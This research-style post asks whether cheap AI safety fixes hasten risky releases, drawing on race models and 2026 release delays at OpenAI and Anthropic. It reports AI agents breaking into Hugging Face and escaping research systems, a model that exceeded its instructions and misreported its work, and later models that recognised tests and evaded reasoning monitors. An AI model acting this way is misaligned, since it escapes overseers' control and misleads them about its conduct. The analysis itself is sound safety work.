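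Robert Trager and colleagues developed a less encouraging model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces it with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. In the model, companies can use a safety improvement either to become safer or to build more capable systems at the same level of risk. Competition pushes them towards greater capability, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

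As in Trammell's model, further safety improvements do reduce the danger once companies reach a ceiling on capability. A small reduction in the cost of safety may therefore not reduce the danger at all, while a large one reduces it a great deal. Modeling Cooperation mentions that total risk can even rise when safety gets cheaper, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers very unlikely to hold.

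*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or first learn how to make it safer. When the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer. This agrees with the simple condition, because w is high for a technology that both states are holding back. The model also predicts less restraint between bitter rivals. A state that is close behind a hated competitor will cut corners on safety to gamble for the lead, so a fix mostly removes danger that the state would have accepted anyway.

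### Cheaper computing and cheaper safety

AI companies' safety work and capability work both rely largely on computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that cheaper computing can make safety less affordable.

In their model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, p, and safety, s, follow these formulas:

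p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive that computing is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the returns diminish. If α is 0.5, a company has to quadruple the computing it uses for safety to double s. Safety, s, is the odds that a company does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance. A company's chance of winning the contest is its share of the total performance, and no one gets the prize if there is a disaster.

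The exponent θ measures the alignment tax. If a company improves its performance by 1% without spending more on safety, s falls by about θ%. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe. If θ is zero, performance does not affect safety, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a product with little or no alignment tax, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that is not both capable and safe.

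Their main result for identical companies is that more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. A company has nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, and computing becomes so cheap that the company doubles what it spends on both performance and safety. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 6.4 to one, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 86%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 10.7 to one, a 91% chance. The companies in the model also adjust how they divide their spending, but this doesn't change the threshold.

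Jensen and colleagues had a computer find the companies' best strategies for many combinations of parameter values and checked that the pattern held each time. They did not prove it algebraically, and they call such findings robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both performance and safety, whereas a better safety method lowers only the cost of safety. In the model, a better method is a higher A, which gives every company more safety for the same computing. Jensen and colleagues focus on the price of computing, but the effect of a higher A also follows from their equations.

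The trick is to measure the companies' inputs in money instead of units of computing. If computing costs c per unit, a company that spends a given sum gets 1/c times as many units. For identical companies, A and c then affect the outcome only through the product

A × c^(θβ − α)

A price change that applies to everyone has no other effect, because it gives no company an advantage in the contest. When θ is above α/β, the exponent is positive, so more expensive computing works exactly like a higher A. When θ is below α/β, it works like a lower A. According to the result, safety improves in the first case and gets worse in the second, so a higher A goes with a safer outcome in both. A method that makes safety cheaper for every company therefore reduces the chance of disaster whether the alignment tax is high or low, while cheaper computing increases it when the tax is high.

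This result favors making safe methods cheap, but it assumes, as the earlier race model does, that companies cannot enter or fully leave the contest, so none can hold a product back until it is safe. They can respond to cheaper safety only by shifting their spending, and in this model that response never outweighs the direct benefit. The result also requires the method to work as well as companies think it does. Jensen and colleagues point out that a company that believes A is high thinks it can be safe with less investment. A method that raises only companies' estimate of A would therefore lead them to spend less on safety, with no offsetting benefit.

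### What a month of delay is worth

The hardest number to find for the break-even condition is v, the fall in risk from each month of waiting. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates something similar for the period when AI progress is fastest. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

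If the laboratories race, each puts 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If they instead all follow one rule that maximises their joint profits, each puts in 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%. The rule ignores losses to anyone outside the laboratories, so they slow down only to protect their own future profits.

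These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at 50%. The model calculates the 69 months from these inputs. Gan also tries a milder scenario, in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

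Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in cumulative hazard when slower research lengthens the period by a month. Cumulative hazard adds up the danger at every moment, so it can exceed 100%. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. When the laboratories race, the value of a month is 8.3%, so H falls by 0.083 and the probability falls from 75% to about 73%, or by 2 points instead of 8. If only one of the three laboratories slows down and the others carry on as before, the fall is about 0.7 points.

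These results are close to the 1 point assumed for v in the break-even example, but they are not evidence for it, because Gan's model estimates the value of a month gained by slowing research. A laboratory that slows its research reaches every later level of capability with more safety knowledge. A company that delays releasing a finished model while its researchers train the next one has not slowed its research, so its delay is probably worth less.

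A month of delay has value only because of what people learn about safety in that time. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research removes about 8% of the hazard still ahead. But a slower laboratory also spends longer with systems that are already dangerous, so the delay would have negative value if nobody learned anything from it. Waiting without safety work could therefore be worse than it appears in the break-even table, at least for a system that is dangerous even before release.

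The model also shows why a company might refuse to wait even when waiting is valuable. Laboratories under a shared rule accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, while a racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize, because a laboratory that slows down on its own gives its rivals a better chance of winning. The rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

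A single laboratory's restraint achieves correspondingly little. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In the break-even condition, v should therefore be much lower when a developer waits alone than when its rivals wait too.

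Gan tests two ways of increasing safety without limiting speed. The first makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, which leaves nothing for customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

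The other test is closer to a cheaper fix, because it makes safety research more productive at no extra cost. If each month of research yields 25% more safety knowledge and the laboratories do not change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories speed up, putting 61% of their computing into capability research, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain, so better safety research still reduces the danger.

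This result is more favourable to cheap safety methods than Dai's argument, largely because the two concern different kinds of progress. Safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces every part of the danger at once, whereas fixing one visible flaw leaves the others unchanged. If the laboratories in the model sped up by the same amount but got less than a quarter of the safety gain, the danger would be greater than before.

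### A safety threshold that rises by itself

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. If either company's capability is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Otherwise there is no danger. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

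The model does not include a cost of reaching the threshold. The threshold rises at the same rate whatever the companies do, and development costs them nothing. The model therefore cannot show directly what a cheaper path to safety would do. But a fix could make the threshold rise faster, or make it less dangerous to be above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that a faster-rising threshold strengthens the companies' incentive to pace themselves, while less danger above it strengthens their incentive to race.

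A numerical case makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a company's own progress increases its profits at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 1, and that the threshold rises at half the companies' top speed. Suppose also that the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. The formulas then give three ranges:

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | What the companies can settle into |
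|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Let the rate of disaster above the threshold be 0.9, so that either racing or permanent pacing could last. A fix that raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 of top speed lowers the two boundaries to 0.4 and 0.8. The rate is now above both, so racing cannot last. If a fix instead lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.4, permanent pacing cannot last.

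Whether the second kind of fix does harm depends on what the companies were doing before. If they were already racing, the fix lowers their chance of a disaster within one unit of time from 59% to 33%. If they were pacing, they had no risk, and the fix gives them a reason to start a race with a 33% risk. Whether they were racing or pacing plays the same role here as w in the break-even condition. But in this model both can be stable under identical circumstances, so an outsider could know everything about the companies' profits and dangers and still not know whether they would be racing or pacing when a fix arrived.

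Faster safety progress may not be enough to end a race either. If the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the companies can advance, because each company still expects the other to race and would lose its lead by slowing down alone. If companies can also hide their internal progress until they deploy a model, one can build a lead before the other notices, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to sustain pacing.

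## Whether unsolved visible problems have delayed AI releases

The argument against cheap fixes assumes that some developers will hold a model back while a problem they understand remains unsolved. When Dai published the argument in 2025, his critics doubted that such developers existed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models and gave safety as the reason, so the assumption can now be compared with what some developers have done.

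Some of these delays affected a model's release, and others affected its training. The halt assumption is about release. A company that stops training its next model for two weeks keeps selling its current one and may later make up the lost time. A training pause is therefore weaker evidence than a delayed release that visible problems keep flawed systems from the public.

### Policies that make safeguards a condition of release

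OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to stating the halt assumption. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful persuasion and AI self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the company promises to delay deployment or add safeguards until the risk has fallen.

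The thresholds can be specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks exploiting them, all without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

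Such a policy makes release conditional on a fix, which supports Dai's claim that solving a legible problem brings deployment forward, but only for the dangers the policy lists. Nobody can apply a threshold to a flaw that has no test, so most of the philosophical problems that worry Dai could never delay a release under this kind of policy.

Anthropic's equivalent, its Responsible Scaling Policy, used to be stronger. It committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in a February 2026 update, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Under the new version, 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

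A missing safeguard was a sufficient reason to stop under the old wording, but under the new wording it is sufficient only when rivals are far behind. On paper, this change strengthens the case for giving Anthropic a fix when the race is close, because the fix is then less likely to end a delay and more likely to remove a danger from a model that would have been released anyway.

However, Anthropic has not followed the new wording very closely. It had its Mythos-class models in the same month that it withdrew the promise, but kept them from general release until June. In November it announced two further delays, although Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The written policy seems to be a poor guide both to when the company will delay a release and to when it won't.

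### A release that followed the safeguards

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is the clearest case of a fix permitting a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the unreleased Astra had done much better at programming and hacking in tests over the previous few days. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

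OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and told the White House it planned to delay the release. It always meant to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

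Further tests confirmed the worry. In one, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating, and in the same announcement judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

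OpenAI had left Astra's dangerous ability in place but trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added software to monitor for misuse, and restricted who could use the model for advanced hacking work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public got the same model with tighter safeguards.

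This sequence fits Dai's premises well. A visible danger delayed a release, safeguards reduced the danger to a level the company could accept, and the release followed within days. A researcher who had supplied equally good safeguards in early August might have brought the release forward by up to four weeks. But OpenAI might not have waited indefinitely without these safeguards. Its managers might have accepted weaker ones after two months, or released Astra only to businesses.

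For one of these safeguards, OpenAI built on the activation classifiers it had already added to GPT-5.6 to detect misuse, which are similar to the probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether OpenAI borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently, a type of safeguard that takes little compute reached a third major developer, which is what those who want to lower the alignment tax hope for. But the safeguard then became part of the case for releasing a model with Critical hacking abilities, which is what Dai fears.

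OpenAI released Astra with some problems unsolved. The model failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests in the jailbreak tests, and OpenAI relied on other layers of defence to catch them. The company also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more often than it wanted. Astra's system card has sections on deception of users, unintended communication between agents and evasion of monitors, so OpenAI's staff had at least looked for these problems before release.

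It was unclear how well Astra obeyed limits. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in that summer, and added forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Partly on this basis, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's systems rely on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differ, so both results may be correct. A flaw can look solved on one test and still appear on another, so a release date depends on which test the company trusts.

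### Two pauses in training

The break-in had caused a separate delay. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. It first responded by stopping its most capable models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

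OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made during the pause, including stricter isolation of research systems and wider monitoring. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

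OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, more than five weeks after disclosing the break-in. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, however, that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued.

The second pause began less than a month after the restart. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the incident after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August the company had set a standard for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they could not dismiss the alert within half an hour.

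OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and letting them use tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", in a statement quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

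OpenAI used part of those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moving from one system to another, reaching the live internet and communicating across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and blocked internet access before resuming.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a short wait can expose flaws nobody had noticed, and the case against cheap fixes depends on this being true. If the pause had ended earlier, some of the escape routes might have stayed open. But all the flaws OpenAI found were of the kind that had caused the pause. A team that spends 11 days trying to escape from a computer system will find ways out, but it is unlikely to notice a flaw like the bad advice in the biology example.

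The search was also incomplete. On 22 October the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards for released products. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

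### A cancelled release and its replacement

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the halt assumption than either training pause, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October and did not. The company announced the decision on 28 September, after its own tests found that the model exceeded its instructions. The model continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and sometimes misreported what it had done.

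These faults were closely related to an improvement. OpenAI had made the model more persistent, so it gave up less often when a task became difficult. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as telling reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI could have sold the extra persistence immediately but chose to give it up for a time, which is an alignment tax.

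The delay hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale, so customers waiting for the new version still had a very capable OpenAI product. A company without a recent model to sell would lose more by waiting. The researcher in the biology example would therefore learn something useful by asking what the laboratory already sells.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The cancelled model had been due in October, but OpenAI had not published an exact date, so customers waited somewhere between about two and a half weeks and about seven weeks for an improved model.

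It is doubtful whether the visible problem had been solved by then. According to OpenAI's account of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1, which it cancelled, though GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than that model.

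OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, so the company adjusted what the model refuses. Two other findings are more troubling because they make any other flaws harder to notice. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi sees no plan at OpenAI to correct this evasion and expects the monitoring to lose most of its value where it is most needed.

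OpenAI's staff had found, measured and published these problems, and the company still released the model. This appears to be a counterexample to the halt assumption, unless the executives who approved the release understood the problems less well than the safety staff did. In that case, the problems were still illegible to the people making the decision, and Dai's argument would imply that researchers should explain them better. If the executives did understand the problems and released the model anyway, better explanations would achieve little. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

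OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry, and cancelling a second release would have looked much worse than cancelling the first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that Astra came out days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had the longest disclosed wait for a finished model. According to Constantin, Amodei presents the four months before the general release of the Mythos-class models as a sacrifice for safety. The partners who could use the models during that time were working on cyber defence, which suggests that hacking ability was the visible problem here too.

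A restricted release of this kind complicates Dai's account of why waiting is useful. He wants the time for research on hidden flaws in AI, but the partners could use it to repair ordinary software before attackers got a similar model. Those repairs make the eventual release less dangerous even if the model doesn't change. If a fix had led Anthropic to release Mythos two months earlier, the partners would have had two months less for repairs, which would be a loss even if the model had no hidden flaws.

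Amodei announced two more delays on 30 November, in the sequel to a September essay that had called for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of some new models it had already trained.

No incident or known flaw caused the training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment work in general. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people to this work from teams that train and run its models, was now moving well over a hundred, and had repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These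 figures suggest that a good part of the delay is being spent on safety, although smaller research projects continue as before.

This delay resembles what Dai hoped for when he suggested convincing leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. It is hard for an outside researcher to shorten, because the training is not waiting for a fix to any particular problem. Johnson reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him.

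The pause in general release works in the opposite way. It lasts until Anthropic has better defences against misuse, so anyone who gave the company a much better misuse detector in December 2026 would probably bring the release forward. This is a real case of the researcher's dilemma from the biology example. Her answer would depend on what else is wrong with the waiting models, and on whether Anthropic's engineers were about to build the same detector themselves.

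Anthropic has adopted another kind of wait, which lasts a fixed number of days. After training a model that is more capable than its predecessors, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help develop the next ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. Solving a legible problem does not end a fixed wait early, so researchers could work on legible problems without shortening the time for illegible ones, which removes much of the conflict between the two theories of change. However, the 14-day rule covers only this internal use of a model, not its release.

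This does not mean that Amodei accepts the halt assumption as a general rule. He includes developers' willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" among the things that decide whether people lose control of AI. But in a passage quoted by KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He is describing a slower pace with conditions, which would still allow developers to release a model with problems that he considers tolerable.

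### A release that did not wait

Dai's critics pointed to xAI, whose chatbot Grok published antisemitic "MechaHitler" posts on 8 July 2025. The problem was very easy to see and understand, but xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day.

The case shows that public embarrassment is not always enough to delay a launch, but it is a weak test of the halt assumption. Grok was already in public use, so holding back Grok 4 would not have removed the faulty system, and the company could change the chatbot's instructions within hours. Offensive posts are also much less dangerous than help with a virus or a break-in at another company.

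xAI's conduct does suggest that the chance of waiting varies a great deal between companies. A researcher who assumed that every developer behaves like Anthropic would overestimate the harm of giving xAI a fix, and one who generalised from xAI would underestimate the harm of giving the same fix to Anthropic.

### How the waits compare

| Case | Visible problem | What waited | What ended the wait | What remained |
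|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts by the existing Grok | Nothing | No wait | Not clear |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | Probably hacking ability | General release, for four months | Not clear | Not clear |
| OpenAI's training, July and August 2026 | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Training, for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements | Some smaller runs still on hold |
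| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Release, for several weeks at most | Refusal training, monitoring and restricted access | The ability itself, and some successful jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model had reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use, for 11 days | Repairs and a block on internet access | Repairs that outside reviewers had not verified |
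| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding instructions and misreporting work | Release, cancelled | GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November | Omitted obstacles, awareness of tests, evasion of monitors |
| Some Anthropic models, November 2026 | Inadequate detection of misuse | General release, with no end date | Still waiting on 30 November | Detection of misuse |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None in particular | Start of training, for at least six weeks | Planned for January | Not yet known |

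The problems that caused delays were easy to describe. Most involved a model that could break into computer systems or had done so. GPT-6.1 exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, which are faults that anyone who has employed people understands. Awareness of tests and evasion of monitors take longer to explain and have no obvious victim, and they did not stop the release of GPT-6.2. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems, but eight cases from three companies are too few to prove a rule.

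It also means that his advice applies to fairly ordinary technical work. Safety researchers already measure the flaws that did not delay GPT-6.2, which are not problems about metaethics or the foundations of probability. An executive might change their mind after seeing a convincing demonstration that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

The delays were shorter than a strong version of the halt assumption would imply. In December 2022, Christiano predicted that concern about AI risk would cause a delay of about three to six months if the risks looked significant but somewhat subtle. He expected one to two years in his median scenario among those that end badly. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay difficult. A participant in the same discussion who was much more pessimistic about alignment agreed with these estimates.

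Only the Mythos delay falls within Christiano's lower range. OpenAI's two general pauses in training add up to 25 days, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 came at most seven weeks after the planned date. The comparison is rough, because Christiano was predicting the total delay that concern would cause, not the length of a single postponement. He also expected much more alarming evidence than exists so far, such as exercises showing that an AI coup had a real chance of succeeding. The 2026 delays could be the start of a longer total delay.

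He described one way that even good evidence might fail. Everyone might become aware of a danger that is hard to fix or measure, wait a little and then carry on. The move from GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2 looks like a small example of this. OpenAI found a problem, waited some weeks and released a model that still had part of it.

A fix does less harm if the developer would have waited only a short time without it, because it removes less delay. With the numbers from the break-even calculation, shortening the wait from three months to six weeks raises the chance of waiting above which a fix does net harm from 62.5% to about 77%. Anthropic's chance of waiting may well be above that level for some dangers, but it would be surprising if xAI's were anywhere near it.

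Most of these fixes also came from the developers. OpenAI hardened its own research systems, trained its own model to refuse and wrote its own monitors. Outside reviewers mainly looked for weaknesses. If a company's engineers can produce a workable safeguard in four weeks, an outside researcher who solves the same problem will usually bring the release forward by days or weeks at most. Methods published years earlier, such as probes, may have a larger effect on release dates because they allow the engineers to finish so quickly.

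### Undisclosed delays and mixed motives

These cases include only what companies chose to reveal or journalists discovered. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed it on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed the pause was still on. Google revealed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. A company that notices a flaw and quietly releases the model anyway may leave no public record.

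Quiet delays go unrecorded too, but the disclosed cases probably still make developers look more willing to wait than they are. A company benefits from announcing that it has waited. Amodei has described asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic. Nobody has a similar reason to announce that they considered a delay and decided against it.

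The announcements also give one reason, though there may have been several. Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei announced the November delays, and a listed company has to consider how a serious accident would affect its investors as well as the public. A company short of computing power might find it convenient to restrict an expensive model to a few partners. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

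Whether a safety fix would speed up a release depends on why the company delayed it. If Anthropic had held Mythos back partly because it lacked the computers to serve everyone, a perfect safeguard in March would not have brought the general release forward to March.

The hardest thing to establish is when each model would have come out without the fix. OpenAI never published a planned date for GPT-6 Astra, so even the length of its delay is uncertain, and GPT-6.1 shows only that the company was willing to wait seven weeks when a better model was on the way. Developers could make this easier to study if, when they postpone a release, they recorded the date on which they would go ahead even without a safeguard and let an outside auditor publish it afterwards.

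## What training on human feedback did to release dates and to hidden flaws

Researchers have argued in detail about what would have happened without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI developed the method between 2017 and 2020 in the hope of making AI safer. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public at the end of 2022. Some people in AI safety believe that RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by making chatbots profitable. Others worry more that it hides flaws without removing them.

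### How it works and why safety researchers built it

A language model first learns to predict text from the internet. At this stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because a web page that contains one question often contains others. RLHF turns it into something that answers, in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
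3. The language model writes new answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model usually relies on a simple formula. If two answers have the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then be used in place of the raters, so a limited number of human judgements guides a very large amount of training.

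Scores are never a perfect guide to what people want. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. Wedding parties scored best, so the model learned to describe one whatever the prompt was. To limit this, engineers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from how it wrote before the training.

Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough. He writes that the most straightforward plan for alignment is to have people judge a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the system towards actions they judge highly. He foresaw trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those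 methods also learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that learning from such judgements was practical.

Christiano considered using artificial feedback for the first project, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI intending to work on debate, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and a follow-up project made the method look ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

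### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended this work in January 2023, arguing mainly that researchers need basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Few engineers will listen to a warning that RLHF would fail on a speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. Building it also gave researchers practice in turning complicated alignment ideas into working systems.

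Dai restates this in a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*: a less legible problem can have more legible ones as prerequisites. He doubts some details of this dependence, and would ask Christiano whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Christiano raises a more damaging objection to his own case. He had expected methods like debate to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the research planned to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. His team could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas suited to smaller models. An early start on RLHF was valuable mainly for the research that could follow it, so the delay removes much of the benefit he claims.

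He also denied that the work had sped up AI much. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who improve AI systems, and in his view RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits. The more it came to matter to profits, the more certain it would be that somebody else would develop it. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

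Delay could also make later progress more abrupt. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower until they noticed, then faster. Christiano would rather see the first transformative AI come from a training run that costs $10 billion than from one that costs $1 billion, because low spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that withholds a finished model while it trains the next one, since the public may later face a larger jump in ability.

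One commenter tried to turn Christiano's appeal to replaceability against him, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect anyone has in science is to do something sooner or in a different way. His answer seems right, but it means that if his team brought RLHF forward by a year, the team gets blame for a year of commercial benefits as well as credit for a year of safety benefits.

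### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

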